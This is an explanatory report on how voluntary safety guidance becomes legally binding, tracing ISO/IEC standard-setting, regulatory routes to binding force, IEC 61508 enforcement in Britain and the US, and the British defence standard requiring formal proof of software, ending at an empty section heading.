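# How voluntary AI safety guidance becomes binding: adoption histories from 1981 to 2026

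## What it means for guidance to become binding

Voluntary safety guidance is written advice from engineers, academics, companies and public agencies on how to make a technology safer. Nobody is obliged to follow it. Examples include a professional society's handbook, a trade association's coding rules and a company's published safety policy. Much of it concerns assurance, which means producing evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for its use. Guidance becomes binding when ignoring it brings a legal, commercial or regulatory penalty.

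Some guidance documents become binding within a few years, some take decades, and many never do. Between 1981 and 2026, engineers wrote guidance on software and electronics for industrial plant, weapons, cars and medical devices, with very uneven results. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have published their own safety policies, which also start out voluntary.

### How a standards committee works

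The most formal kind of guidance is the consensus standard, a document that a standards body's committee and members agree on. It stays voluntary until something outside the document makes it binding. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish many international consensus standards, including IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry.

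The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, so companies have no vote. Under ISO/IEC (2026), the first single set of procedures for both organisations, a national body joins a committee either as a participating member, which must vote and contribute, or as an observer, which may comment and attend meetings. Smaller working groups of experts do the drafting. National bodies appoint most of these experts, many of whom work in the industry concerned, but the experts act in a personal capacity and do not represent their country. Committees in related fields also send each other liaison representatives, who may speak and submit comments but not vote.

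A project starts when two-thirds of the participating members voting approve it and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, supply experts. The experts write a working draft. Members then comment on successive versions until the chair judges that they have reached consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". Objectors have a right to be heard, but they have no veto because consensus need not be unanimous.

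Next, every national body, including those outside the committee, has 12 weeks to vote on what ISO and IEC call the enquiry draft. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. If the committee then makes technical changes, the revised text normally goes to a six-week final vote under the same thresholds.

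A minority can therefore stop a standard. Nine no votes block it if 24 participating members vote, and eleven block it if 40 national bodies vote in all. The rules also forbid yes votes conditional on changes, so a country that finds a draft unacceptable has to vote no and list its technical reasons. The committee then has a list of amendments that might change that country's vote, and these can weaken the text or improve it. ISO/IEC 29500, a standard for office-document files, failed its vote in September 2007. After a meeting to deal with the comments, national bodies had 30 days to change their votes, and the standard passed with 75% of participating members in favour and 14% of all votes against, as Quality Digest reported.

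Committees also publish documents that fall short of a full standard:

| Document | When a committee uses it | What it may contain | Vote needed to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| International standard | The members agree on a settled text | Requirements | Two-thirds of participating members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Technical specification | The subject is still developing, or a draft standard failed its vote | Requirements | Two-thirds of participating members voting |
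| Publicly available specification | The market needs something urgently | Requirements | Simple majority of participating members voting |
| Technical report | The committee wants to publish background, such as a survey or a rationale | Information only, without requirements or recommendations | Simple majority of participating members voting |

A technical report gives a regulator nothing to enforce. A publicly available specification offers outside organisations a shortcut, because a committee may adopt a document that one of them has already published. Within six years, the committee must convert the specification into another type of document or let it lapse.

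### Six routes to binding force

None of these votes obliges a company to do anything. Guidance becomes binding when a legislature, regulator, buyer or court makes it so, and this happens in six main ways.

Incorporation by reference is the plainest way for guidance to become binding. A law or regulation names a standard and so makes its contents compulsory. Philadelphia did this indirectly when it adopted the 2018 International Building Code, which names standards from the American organisation ASTM. The binding text stays the same even when the standard is updated. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of *Am. Soc’y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026), ASTM has since updated nine of the ten standards in dispute, but the 2018 code still incorporates the old editions. A US Department of Energy rule, which FindLaw (2025) reproduces, expressly states that a standards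 body's later amendment has no effect on the regulations until the department adopts it. The practice is very common in the United States, where NIST's *Standards Incorporated by Reference (SIBR) Database* lists 8,719 separate standards in federal regulations, even with some categories left out.

The European Union prefers presumption of conformity. Legislators set broad requirements, and the European Commission asks one of three recognised European standards organisations to write the technical detail as a harmonised standard. Once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. The standards for medical devices, for example, rest on a request that the Commission sent to two of the organisations in April 2021, according to its *Harmonised standards* for that sector. Use of such standards stays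 voluntary, and a manufacturer may choose another technical solution, according to the Commission's general guidance, also titled *Harmonised standards*. But that manufacturer has to demonstrate compliance without the presumption, which gives most firms a reason to use the standard. The EU AI Act uses the same mechanism. Its weakness is that a cited standard may not cover every necessary aspect, as the German occupational-safety commission KAN warns in *Presumption of conformity*.

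The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 gives British firms a general duty to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), interprets that phrase using recognised good practice, meaning the standards of risk control that it accepts as satisfying the law in a given case. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases and the use of good practice* (2003) lists ISO and IEC standards and guidance from trade federations among the possible sources. Inspectors expect relevant good practice "as a minimum", and a firm that prefers another method must show that it leaves the risks no greater. An inspector can therefore hold a factory to an IEC standard that no Act of Parliament mentions. Official codes of practice carry more weight. If prosecutors prove that a firm did not follow the relevant part of one, the court will find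 the firm at fault unless it can show that it complied with the law in some other way. HSE (2025) has announced that it is reviewing the wider set of inspectors' guidelines.

Contracts can also make guidance binding, without any regulator. If a buyer writes a guidance document into its terms, a supplier that ignores the document is in breach. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of the World Bank, whose policies on environmental assessment and the treatment of indigenous peoples became legally binding once the Bank put them into loan agreements. A contract binds only its parties, though a large customer can impose the same terms on hundreds of suppliers.

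Courts are less predictable. In a negligence suit, the court decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, and in some product cases it decides whether the design matched the "state of the art" at the time of sale. If a brake controller fails and an injured driver sues, the driver's lawyer can cite the industry's own software standard and ask why the manufacturer did not follow it. The manufacturer cannot know beforehand how much weight the court will give its answer. Legislators can reduce that uncertainty with a safe harbour, a rule that protects a firm from some liability if it followed a named standard.

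Finally, a statute may require the practice without naming the document that first recommended it. Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* traces the EU AI Act's requirements on transparency, accountability and fundamental rights to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group wrote in 2019. This kind of influence is harder to establish than incorporation, because the experts and the legislators may both have drawn on older ideas. Matching wording or a drafting record is much stronger evidence than a shared vocabulary.

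The way guidance becomes binding affects whether firms must follow later revisions. A regulation that names the 2018 edition holds firms to that edition until the regulation is amended. HSE, by contrast, treats good practice as changing with technology and cost. It expects firms to examine existing plant when a code sets a higher standard, and to upgrade it where reasonably practicable.

### Measuring how binding a rule is

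There are many gradations between a suggestion and a criminal offence. Abbott, Snidal and their colleagues, who are political scientists and lawyers, separate them along three dimensions. Obligation is how strongly a rule legally binds the people or states it addresses. Precision is how clearly the rule defines the conduct it calls for. Delegation is how much authority an outside body, such as a court or an agency, has to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes about it.

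Obligation, precision and delegation can vary independently. The group rates technical standards low on obligation, high on precision and low on delegation. A good committee therefore already supplies the precision, but its document lacks a legal duty and an outside judge.

To illustrate the grading, suppose that in 2010 a trade association of warehouse-robot makers advises operators to test each emergency stop every 30 days and withdraw any robot that takes longer than half a second to halt. In 2020 a government turns this advice into a regulation that requires operators to test emergency stops at suitable intervals and withdraw unsafe robots. Inspectors may issue fines, and courts hear appeals.

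| Measure | 2010 advice | 2020 regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Low: a recommendation from a body that cannot make law | High: an unconditional legal duty |
| Precision | High: a stated interval and a stopping time | Low: "suitable" and "unsafe" leave wide discretion |
| Delegation | Low: each operator judges its own conduct | High: inspectors and courts decide |

The same step made the rule binding and weakened its wording. Whether safety suffered depends largely on the last row. Abbott and colleagues note that vague rules with strong delegation are common and can work well. American antitrust law, for example, began with a broad prohibition that courts made more exact case by case. Where no outside body has the authority to interpret a vague rule, the organisations it is meant to restrain usually interpret it themselves. A precise rule is not necessarily a strict one. In their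 example, drivers who normally do 50 miles per hour may slow down for a sign that reads "drive slowly" but not for a limit of 55.

The group devised these measures for treaties and other international arrangements, which sometimes harden quickly. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was legally binding but mostly general, and two years later the Montreal Protocol added precise and elaborate rules. The measures describe only rules and procedures. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left out how strict a rule is and whether anyone complies with it, so a rule can score high on all three measures and still require little or be widely evaded.

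### Telling adoption from dilution and neglect

A document counts as adopted if its central practice is carried over into a text that firms must take into account, and if somebody can name the penalty for disregarding that text and the body that would impose it. Praise from a minister or a company's statement that it "aligns with" a standard is not enough.

Dilution is the weakening of a requirement from one version to the next, and it can be identified by comparing the versions. The usual signs are a "shall" that has become a "should", a narrower scope, a new exemption, or a self-assessment in place of an outside check. A change is not always dilution, since a committee may drop a requirement because it proved useless or replace it with a better one. A requirement can also be diluted and still be adopted, as the robot regulation shows.

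It is harder to show that a document was ignored, because that means showing an absence. A document can reasonably be called ignored if, after five years, no law, regulator, court or known contract relies on it and there is no evidence that it changed what firms do. Five years is the longest that ISO and IEC allow before a standard's first review. The judgment has to stay provisional because outsiders often can't see private contracts. A neglected document's ideas can also reappear under another title.

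Even when a firm clearly adopts guidance, its daily work may not change. It may appoint a safety manager, write the required procedures and obtain a certificate while its engineers go on building the product as before. Organisational sociologists call this decoupling, because the formal structure satisfies outsiders whose approval the organisation needs while the actual work follows practical pressures. Decoupling need not involve fraud, since rules written for a whole industry often fit a particular workshop badly, and staff may work conscientiously around them. But a decoupled organisation has reason to avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap. Certificates and manuals are therefore poor evidence that practice changed, and inspection findings, test results and injury rates are better evidence.

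### Rival explanations

Six explanations compete to account for why one document binds and another does not.

Accidents are the obvious explanation for why voluntary guidance becomes binding. A disaster makes a risk visible, and officials under pressure adopt whatever text is available. If this is right, guidance would become binding soon after notorious failures, and guidance about harms that have not yet happened would take longer. The threat of law could produce a similar burst of activity without a disaster, if firms accept a voluntary document to avoid a stricter statute. In that case, adoption would come before legislation, and firms' commitment would weaken once the threat receded.

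Whether guidance becomes binding may instead depend on existing law. Britain already had its general safety duty of 1974, so HSE could give weight to a new standard without asking Parliament. Nuclear firms usually meet that duty by applying established good practice and standards, according to the British government publication *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*. If existing law is the deciding factor, even excellent guidance should remain voluntary in any field that has no general safety duty and no inspector, including after accidents.

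A standard's cost to established firms would influence its adoption in committee as well as in the market. These firms employ many of the people who know enough to draft a standard, and they can lobby the national bodies that vote on it. A standard that describes what they already do should pass easily, while one that would force them to redesign products should meet resistance. Pasqua makes the related point that firms may ignore voluntary guidelines when commercial pressure is strong. This explanation is easy to check because, if it is right, the clauses that weaken between drafts should be the ones that are expensive to comply with.

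Engineers would probably like strength of evidence to explain when guidance becomes binding. This explanation has some official support, since before HSE recognises a practice, it must be satisfied that the practice takes account of technical feasibility, the degree of risk control achieved, and the costs and benefits. If the explanation is right, a well-tested practice should become binding sooner than one that merely sounds sensible. A practice with excellent trial results that regulators left alone for years would be evidence against it.

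The last explanation is that individuals carry a text from one committee to the next. ISO/IEC rules allow this through liaison representatives and experts who serve in a personal capacity. If these people are decisive, the same names should recur across successive documents, and a proposal should stall when its advocate retires or changes jobs.

Several of these causes may operate in one case. An accident can prompt a legislature to create the legal provision that later makes guidance binding, and a credible threat of law changes the consequences of refusal for an established firm. The order of events helps to separate the causes, as does comparing pairs of documents that dealt with similar hazards but had different outcomes. Successful guidance leaves a fuller record than guidance that nobody used, so a collection of famous standards will exaggerate how often voluntary guidance becomes binding.

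## 1981 to 2016: industrial control systems and IEC 61508

A chemical plant usually has a control system that runs the process and a separate protection system that intervenes when something goes wrong, for example by closing a feed valve when the pressure in a vessel passes a set limit. Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on these systems working correctly. For decades, the protection systems consisted mainly of relief valves and electrical relays, even at refineries that already used computers to control the process.

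Computers could check themselves constantly and handle more complicated safety logic. But a computer can fail in very many ways, and nobody can test every combination of inputs it may meet in use (Brazendale, *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector*, 1995). Engineers therefore have to prevent mistakes during design, because tests at the end will not find them all. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (2011), firms in the early years planned the introduction of computer control poorly, specified safety requirements inadequately and kept documents that did not match the plant.

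### HSE's guidelines

HSE issued a small booklet, *Microprocessors in Industry*, in 1981. That year, an association of large firms that buy and use engineering equipment, later called EEMUA, published its own handbook on microprocessors. Writing on the association's behalf in *Non Self Acting Safety Systems for the Process Industries*, Black recounted that its members decided in 1983 that they also needed a document on safety, but suspended the work in 1984 when HSE announced that it would write one.

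HSE began consulting industry on three draft documents in August 1984 (Bell, 1986, *Guidance on the Use of Programmable Electronic Systems*). That December a minister told Parliament that HSE intended to publish in 1985 (Hansard, 1984), but the guidelines did not appear until 1987. EEMUA commented on the drafts and then wrote a narrower guide for the process industry, because both it and HSE thought the general text was too broad to serve that industry alone.

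The guidelines set out a fixed sequence of steps for designers: assess the hazards, identify what the plant needed to stay safe, decide how safe it had to be, design the protection, audit it with a questionnaire and check the result against the original requirements. Jones, of HSE, wrote in *Safety Overview of Computer Control for Chemical Plant* that the guidelines "carry no legal weight", and firms were free to use their own methods.

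But HSE had trained its inspectors in the guidelines, and they compared the systems on site with the recommended procedure. An inspector who found a dangerous deficiency might suggest a remedy from the guidelines. If the company neither adopted it nor found an equally effective alternative, HSE could take enforcement action under the general duties in the 1974 Act for leaving the danger in place, since ignoring the guidelines was not itself an offence.

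HSE set up this arrangement with little evidence, because its accident records rarely described control-system failures in enough detail to show a pattern. When Jones wrote, after the guidelines had come out, HSE had about fifty usable reports, all from the previous few months. About half involved software problems, such as a poor specification or unauthorised changes to a program, and a tenth came from faulty computer hardware.

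### The 34 incidents

HSE later analysed 34 control-system incidents and assigned each one to the stage of the system's life at which its primary cause arose. Brazendale gives the percentages, which correspond to these numbers:

| Stage | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 44.1% |
| Changes after commissioning | 7 | 20.6% |
| Design and implementation | 5 | 14.7% |
| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 14.7% |
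| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 5.9% |

Brazendale warned that the sample was too small for statistically significant results and that readers should be careful about generalising from it. But other studies had reached similar conclusions, tracing most software faults to errors in the specification.

In one of HSE's published cases, a faulty specification caused an accident. *Emerging International Standards for Instrument Protection Systems Used in Safety Applications* (Wilson and Black, 1997) describes a chemical reactor whose computer was programmed to hold every setting and sound an alarm if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant. The computer also had to increase the flow of cooling water as soon as catalyst entered the reactor. A fault occurred just after the catalyst went in, so the computer held the cooling water at its old rate. The reactor overheated, and its relief valve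 discharged the reactor's contents into the air. The plant had undergone a hazard analysis, and the program did what its specification required, so a test against that specification would have found nothing wrong.

Because of faults like these, the international standard that followed covers management as well as equipment. It has rules on how a firm plans safety work, who checks that work and how the firm controls later changes.

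### From national documents to an international standard

Feedback on the 1987 guidelines showed demand for a general standard that any industry could use. The IEC set up two studies, one on hardware and one on software, and merged them in the early 1990s. In July 1995 it was due to send the resulting draft, IEC 1508, to national committees, with comments due by mid-November. HSE expected the main parts to be final in late 1996, but the IEC ratified the seven parts, renumbered IEC 61508, between 1998 and 2000. Some of the same people stayed with the subject throughout, including Ron Bell, who described HSE's 1984 consultation and was still writing about the standard's revision two decades later in *Introduction to IEC 61508* (Bell, 2005).

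Germany and the United States were writing their own documents in the same period. The German draft standard VDE 0801 covered computers in safety-related systems, and Brazendale noted that the hardware part of IEC 1508 was similar to it in concept. Another German document, DIN 19250, sorted risks into eight classes. The IEC's drafters used its method in their examples of risk analysis, and use of the German documents then declined, according to *An introduction to Functional Safety and IEC 61508* (2002), a guide from the equipment maker MTL.

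In the United States, the Instrument Society of America (ISA) wrote S84.01 for the process industries. Its committee kept the text consistent with the IEC draft and included a clause listing the main differences. S84.01 was narrower because it assumed a firm had already analysed its hazards, and it emphasised safety management less.

Commercial use began before any of these committees had finished. By 1995 TÜV, the German testing and inspection organisation, was certifying programmable controllers for safety use against VDE 0801, which was still a draft. Manufacturers could show the certificates to customers, which gave the draft commercial value. By 2002 many customers required IEC 61508, according to MTL, which sold certified products and stood to benefit from the trend.

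### How safety integrity levels work

IEC 61508 grades protection by safety integrity level (SIL), one of four grades that set how rarely a safety function may fail. A safety function is a particular protective action, such as closing the feed valve at a set pressure. If the plant needs that action no more than about once a year, the grade depends on the probability that it fails when needed:

| SIL | Failures allowed in 10,000 demands | Factor by which the function makes the accident rarer |
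|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 to 1,000 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 10 to 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 to 10 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.1 to 1 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Suppose that excess pressure in a vessel will cause an explosion unless the protection works. The company decides that one explosion in 20,000 years is tolerable, and its analysis shows that the pressure will rise too high once in 10 years. Brown (2000), in *Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems*, gives the formula. The highest acceptable probability of failure is the tolerable frequency of the accident divided by its frequency without protection:

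(1 ÷ 20,000) ÷ (1 ÷ 10) = 0.0005

In 20,000 years, the plant will need the protection 2,000 times, and the protection may fail only once. That is 5 failures in 10,000 demands, so the company needs SIL 3.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. If the company claimed that the pressure would rise too high only once in 100 years, it could accept 50 failures in 10,000 demands, and SIL 2 would be enough. IEC 61508 therefore bars a company from assuming that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, unless that system also meets the standard. The standard sets no similar limit on the accident frequency that a company may call tolerable, because the drafters considered that a legal question outside its scope.

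This arithmetic suits components that wear out at known rates. Software fails when particular inputs trigger an error in it, and engineers cannot confidently determine how often this will happen. For software, the SIL therefore determines how rigorous the development process must be, and a SIL 3 label is evidence of how a firm developed the software rather than a measured failure rate. SIL 1 calls for sound ordinary engineering under a quality-management system. Higher levels add techniques, up to formal methods (specifying software mathematically and proving that the program meets the specification), which the 1995 draft highly recommended only at SIL 4.

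Even for hardware, a low calculated probability of failure is not enough to justify a high SIL. MTL's guide gives the example of a pressure-protection system that would fail about 0.8 times in 10,000 demands. That is within the range for SIL 4, but the designer may claim only SIL 2 because a fault in a single component could disable the protection. In its technical guidance on control systems, HSE likewise tells assessors of major-hazard sites that a certified SIL for one component does not remove the need to check the complete safety function.

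### Enforcement in Britain

By May 2002 IEC 61508 had replaced the 1987 guidelines as the basis of HSE's advice, although HSE had not yet amended its own text, according to Process Engineering's *Safety standards* (2002). HSE now describes IEC 61508 as "the general benchmark of good practice". The benchmark for chemical plants and refineries is IEC 61511, which adapts the general standard to the process industry. Other committees have adapted IEC 61508 for machinery, nuclear power and, in ISO 26262, cars.

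The benchmark also affects the safety reports that sites holding large quantities of dangerous substances must give the authorities. HSE's *Discipline guidance* offers operators model wording with a blank for the standard they used, and marks IEC 61511 as the preferred answer. Operators may name another standard, but HSE then directs them to separate guidance.

*Duty of care and engineering functional-safety standards* (Ladkin, 2019) makes the stronger claim that since the late 1990s HSE has used conformity with IEC 61508 as a guide to whether it should bring enforcement action after someone is harmed. Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, relies on informal evidence from statements by HSE officers, including one on a mailing list whose archive Ladkin could not trace. But the claim fits both HSE's published benchmark and Jones's account of how inspectors used the earlier guidelines.

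HSE's backing did not ensure that firms understood the standard. According to The 61508 Association's *How Functional Safety has and is impacting the modern world* (2024), many companies at first assumed that their ordinary quality-management systems were enough, and process, mechanical and safety engineers took several years to join the instrument specialists in using the standard. The association links poor management of functional safety to later accidents, including the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. It also reports great improvement over the decade to 2024, but it gives no accident rates, and it exists to promote functional safety. It says some countries, which it does not name, have gone further than Britain and made functional-safety standards compulsory by law.

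### Enforcement in the United States

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace-safety regulator, requires employers whose processes use highly hazardous chemicals to document that their equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". When OSHA issued this rule in 1992, it declined to incorporate every relevant consensus standard by reference, so it was unclear to firms which documents would count.

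In reply to a question from ISA, OSHA said in March that S84.01 was an acceptable practice because it was a national consensus standard (OSHA, 2000). An employer would be in compliance if it documented its choice of S84.01 and met all the requirements of the standard and OSHA's related rules. But OSHA refused to make S84.01 the only acceptable practice and said it would consider conformity "among other factors". It also warned that employers at the many plants outside the chemicals rule might breach the general duty clause, which requires them to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards, if their protection systems did not conform to S84.01 and could seriously harm employees.

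OSHA influenced S84.01 before accepting it. *ANSI/ISA standard affects existing SISs* (Summers, 2005) reports that OSHA reviewed the standard, asked for a grandfather clause, and issued its letter after confirming that the clause was included. The clause lets owners keep equipment built to older practices if they determine and document that it is safely designed, maintained, inspected, tested and operated. When the United States adopted IEC 61511 in 2004 as the new edition of S84.01, this clause was the only change to the international text. It spared established firms an expensive refit, but it hardly weakened the law, since OSHA's own rule already treated old equipment in much the same way.

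On April 23, 2004, an explosion at the Formosa Plastics plant in Illiopolis, Illinois, killed five workers and seriously injured three. OSHA cited the company that October. One item alleged that Formosa had not documented that its controllers, installed before 1997, complied with good practices "such as ANSI/ISA 84.01". OSHA also said that nobody had maintained, inspected or tested the devices and that the company did not control access to them. Another item referred to the safety integrity levels that S84.01 requires firms to determine.

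The citation shows that old equipment did not excuse an owner who had neglected it. By writing "such as", OSHA also kept to its 2000 position that S84.01 was one example of good practice among others. The items that Summers quotes concern upkeep and records, and in them OSHA does not allege that a control-system failure caused the explosion. A citation is only an accusation, which an employer can contest.

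OSHA's *RAGAGEP in Process Safety Management Enforcement* (2016), a memorandum to its regional administrators, sets out the agency's general policy on "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices" (RAGAGEP). It replaced a memorandum from the previous year without changing the substance. Employers choose which documents to follow, and may write their own if these represent good practice. If an employer departs from an applicable "shall" in its chosen document, OSHA presumes a violation, but the employer may explain why its approach is still good practice. If the employer departs from a "should", OSHA does not presume a violation, and the inspector has to assess whether the alternative is good enough. Changing "shall" to "should" in a standard therefore makes the inspector's job harder at every plant that uses it.

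When a standard becomes stricter, OSHA requires firms to upgrade existing equipment only if the new edition is expressly retroactive. Firms must still show that the equipment is safe. The memorandum also requires inspectors to notify headquarters if a document appears to have become less protective. OSHA has sometimes decided that provisions in published guidance no longer reflect good practice.

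### Loose wording and legal weight

Much of the flexible wording in IEC 61508 was deliberate. Wilson, of HSE, and Black, of BP, report that most of the difficult disputes during drafting had non-technical causes. Countries had different laws on risk and different relationships between firms and regulators, and industries worked in different ways. Some participants also feared that existing plants would have to meet the new standard. The committee resolved most of these disputes by "careful selection of words" that let firms meet the essential requirements in several ways.

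Some of these changes were little more than relabelling. When several countries objected that safety management was outside its remit, the committee reworded some paragraphs and renamed the section "Management of functional safety". Other changes removed obligations. The draft had required firms to set safety functions and integrity levels for other kinds of protection too, such as relief valves. Some countries thought this could look like instrument engineers telling other engineers how to do their jobs, so the committee diluted the obligation to a requirement to take such protection into account.

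There is still a reasonable case for flexibility. A fixed level of tolerable risk would have conflicted with the law somewhere. French and German law, for example, do not use the British test of what is reasonably practicable, so IEC 61508 includes that test only as information. Designs also varied too much for a single prescription. The committee could agree on methods for working out how well different arrangements of equipment perform, but not on the results. Wilson and Black nevertheless warned readers not to assume that every option in the standard satisfies every country's law.

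Ladkin thinks the wording is too loose for a document that HSE uses in enforcement, and his main example is cyberattack. The first edition required firms to identify hazards from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning misuse arising from common human behaviour. An attack that takes skilled people months to prepare hardly fits that description. The second edition, published in 2010, added "malevolent or unauthorised action". But it says only that a firm "should" analyse foreseeable security threats and, if it finds any, "should" analyse its vulnerabilities and specify security requirements. Engineers do not agree on what these analyses involve, and the clauses do not explicitly oblige firms to fix the weaknesses they find. Under OSHA's 2016 policy, an inspector would not presume a violation if a firm skipped both steps.

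In July 2018 Ladkin proposed that the next edition turn each "should" into a "shall", name analyses that engineers already understand, and oblige firms to meet the resulting security requirements. A rival proposal would remove cybersecurity from the hazard analysis. Its supporters argue that safety and security are different qualities and belong in separate documents. Ladkin suspects an organisational reason as well, since safety and security departments in many firms are poorly equipped to work together.

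Ladkin objects that a firm's duty of care covers foreseeable harm from a break-in even if the standard leaves it out, so if the committee removed the subject, HSE could no longer treat conformity with IEC 61508 as a sign that a firm had met its duty. When someone raised this point in a small group of specialists discussing the two proposals, the chair replied that "we are not concerned with the law here". Ladkin is a party to the dispute and not a lawyer, so his reading of the duty of care calls for some caution. His complaint about the wording is easier to accept because it rests on the clauses themselves.

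The process industry has partly worked around the problem. The second edition of IEC 61511 has specific cybersecurity requirements, and HSE wrote operational guidance for its inspectors because no regulatory and technical framework existed, according to Purewal's *Cyber Security*. Industries without a good standard of their own still depend on IEC 61508. Its third edition was meant to resolve the problem, but the second edition (IEC, 2010) is still sold as the current version.

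## 1989 to 2021: the British defence standard that required mathematical proof

IEC 61508 only recommends formal methods for the most critical software, but Britain's Ministry of Defence (MoD) required them. In 1991 it issued Interim Defence Standard 00-55, which obliged suppliers of safety-critical software to specify it mathematically and prove that the program met the specification. As the customer, the MoD could write the standard into its contracts without a statute or a committee vote. It declared the standard obsolete in 2005, and the version it published in 2021 mainly refers suppliers to civil standards.

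### The draft and its opponents

The techniques came largely from universities. In 1969 Tony Hoare published a way of reasoning mathematically about programs, and in the early 1980s researchers at Oxford developed Z, a notation for specifying what a program should do (Jones and Thomas, 2020, *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK*). A team at Southampton later created SPARK, a restricted version of the Ada programming language that suits mathematical checking.

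Tierney (1991), in *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56*, dates the MoD's work on the standard to the early 1980s. In the MoD's own account, given by Geary (1991) in *The Background to Defence Standard 00-56*, the trigger was a 1986 report in which ACARD, a government advisory council, publicly expressed concern about safety-critical software.

In April 1989 a minister told Parliament that consultation would settle how far formal methods would be compulsory (Hansard, 1989). Later that month the minister said the MoD preferred international standards where they existed, but had found none adequate for this purpose. Officials were also talking to Britain's representatives on the IEC working group to keep their standard and the IEC's as close as possible (Hansard, 1989).

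The draft standard came out in May 1989 and required formal specification and formal verification. Several defence companies tried to persuade the Ministry of Defence to withdraw it. Amey (2004), in *Dear Sir, Yours faithfully*, recalled that industry representatives at the interim standard's launch "queued up to explain that it wouldn't work" but had no other proposal for improving software. Amey worked for Praxis, a company that sold formal methods and the SPARK tools.

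The dispute over 00-55 was partly about what sort of discipline software engineering should be. Tierney found that people across the British safety-critical software field used the debate to express their hopes and fears, mostly about the place of formal methods. Amey, who supported the standard, suspected that managers who opposed it had taken advice from their star programmers, whose status depended on making the existing methods work.

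The MoD kept the requirement when it issued the interim standard in April 1991. It also issued Interim Defence Standard 00-56 at the same time, which set out how projects should analyse hazards and decide which software was safety-critical. Geary argued that early classification would control costs by exempting systems that did not need such treatment. But when the MoD tried a draft of 00-56 on live projects, contractors struggled to quote a fixed price for the assessment because they had no experience of what it cost.

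### Proving a small program

Suppose a program averages two wind-speed readings, A and B, on a computer that cannot store whole numbers above 127. The specification has two parts. The precondition, which the program may assume, is that A and B are whole numbers from 0 to 100. The postcondition, which the program must satisfy, is that the result equals half of A + B, rounded down. The programmer writes (A + B) ÷ 2.

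A test with readings of 20 and 40 gives the right answer, 30. A proof has to cover every permitted pair of readings. To do this, a tool generates a list of mathematical statements, called verification conditions, that must all be true if the program is correct. One of them is that A + B never exceeds 127. The precondition guarantees only that A + B is no more than 200, so the proof fails, and the programmer discovers that readings of 100 and 100 would overflow the space reserved for the sum. If the programmer reserves a larger space, which holds numbers up to 32,767, the condition becomes true. The other condition, that the result is half the sum rounded down, follows from the code.

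The proof now covers all 10,201 permitted pairs, but it shows only that the program meets its specification. If a helicopter's safety depends on the higher reading rather than the average that the specification calls for, the program is still dangerous even though it has been proved correct.

### Proof and testing on SHOLIS

The MoD made the interim standard compulsory for the Ship Helicopter Operating Limits Information System (SHOLIS), which warns a ship's crew when conditions exceed the limits for a helicopter operation such as landing. Praxis wrote the software. In *The Value of Verification* (1999), King, Hammond and colleagues said they believed SHOLIS was the first project completed under the 1991 standard.

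The engineers wrote a specification of about 300 pages in Z and English and checked the Z with about 150 proofs, mostly by hand. The SPARK tools then generated about 9,000 verification conditions from the code, of which 5,900 concerned errors such as the overflow above. The tools proved 6,800 of the conditions automatically, and engineers dealt with nearly all the rest using an interactive proof tool. The whole project took 19 person-years. King and colleagues recorded how many faults each activity found and how much effort it took. The last column divides the first percentage by the second:

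| Checking activity | Share of all faults found | Share of project effort | Faults found relative to effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the specification | 16% | 2.5% | 6.4 |
| Tests of the complete system | 21.5% | 9.5% | 2.3 |
| Proof of the code | 5.5% | 4% | 1.4 |
| Integration tests | 1% | 1% | 1.0 |
| Tests of separate program units | 16% | 25% | 0.6 |
| Acceptance tests | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.3 |

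Proof of the specification found as many faults as unit testing with a tenth of the effort. This comparison excludes the effort of writing the specification, which Praxis would have written in Z anyway. Including all of that effort lowers the ratio of faults found to effort for proof from 6.4 to 2.1, still more than three times the ratio for unit testing.

A second comparison is more convincing because both methods were applied to the same document. *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (King, Hammond and colleagues, 2000) reports that an independent team wrote system tests from the Z specification while the provers worked on it, and that the two tasks took similar effort. The provers found 50 faults in the specification and the test writers found four, although both the development team and the independent team had already reviewed it. Some of the provers' success came from close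 reading. Ten of the 32 faults found through one kind of proof involved no failure of logic; the prover noticed that the text described the wrong behaviour or left something out.

The case for proving code is weaker. Much of the unit testing came before the code proof and removed faults that proof would also have caught. Testing also found faults in two critical calculations involving rounding, which the proof tools could not model precisely. Acceptance tests exposed problems with requirements outside the Z specification. Amey reports that one such requirement was for the system to keep working while somebody replaced a circuit board.

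SHOLIS was a single project with about 330 recorded faults, which nobody had graded by severity. Three of the four people who reported the results worked for Praxis. The four thought the system's simple design, with one program on one processor, had helped, and they doubted they could have achieved as much on a heavily distributed system. The customer did not inspect any of the proofs.

### Objections and replies

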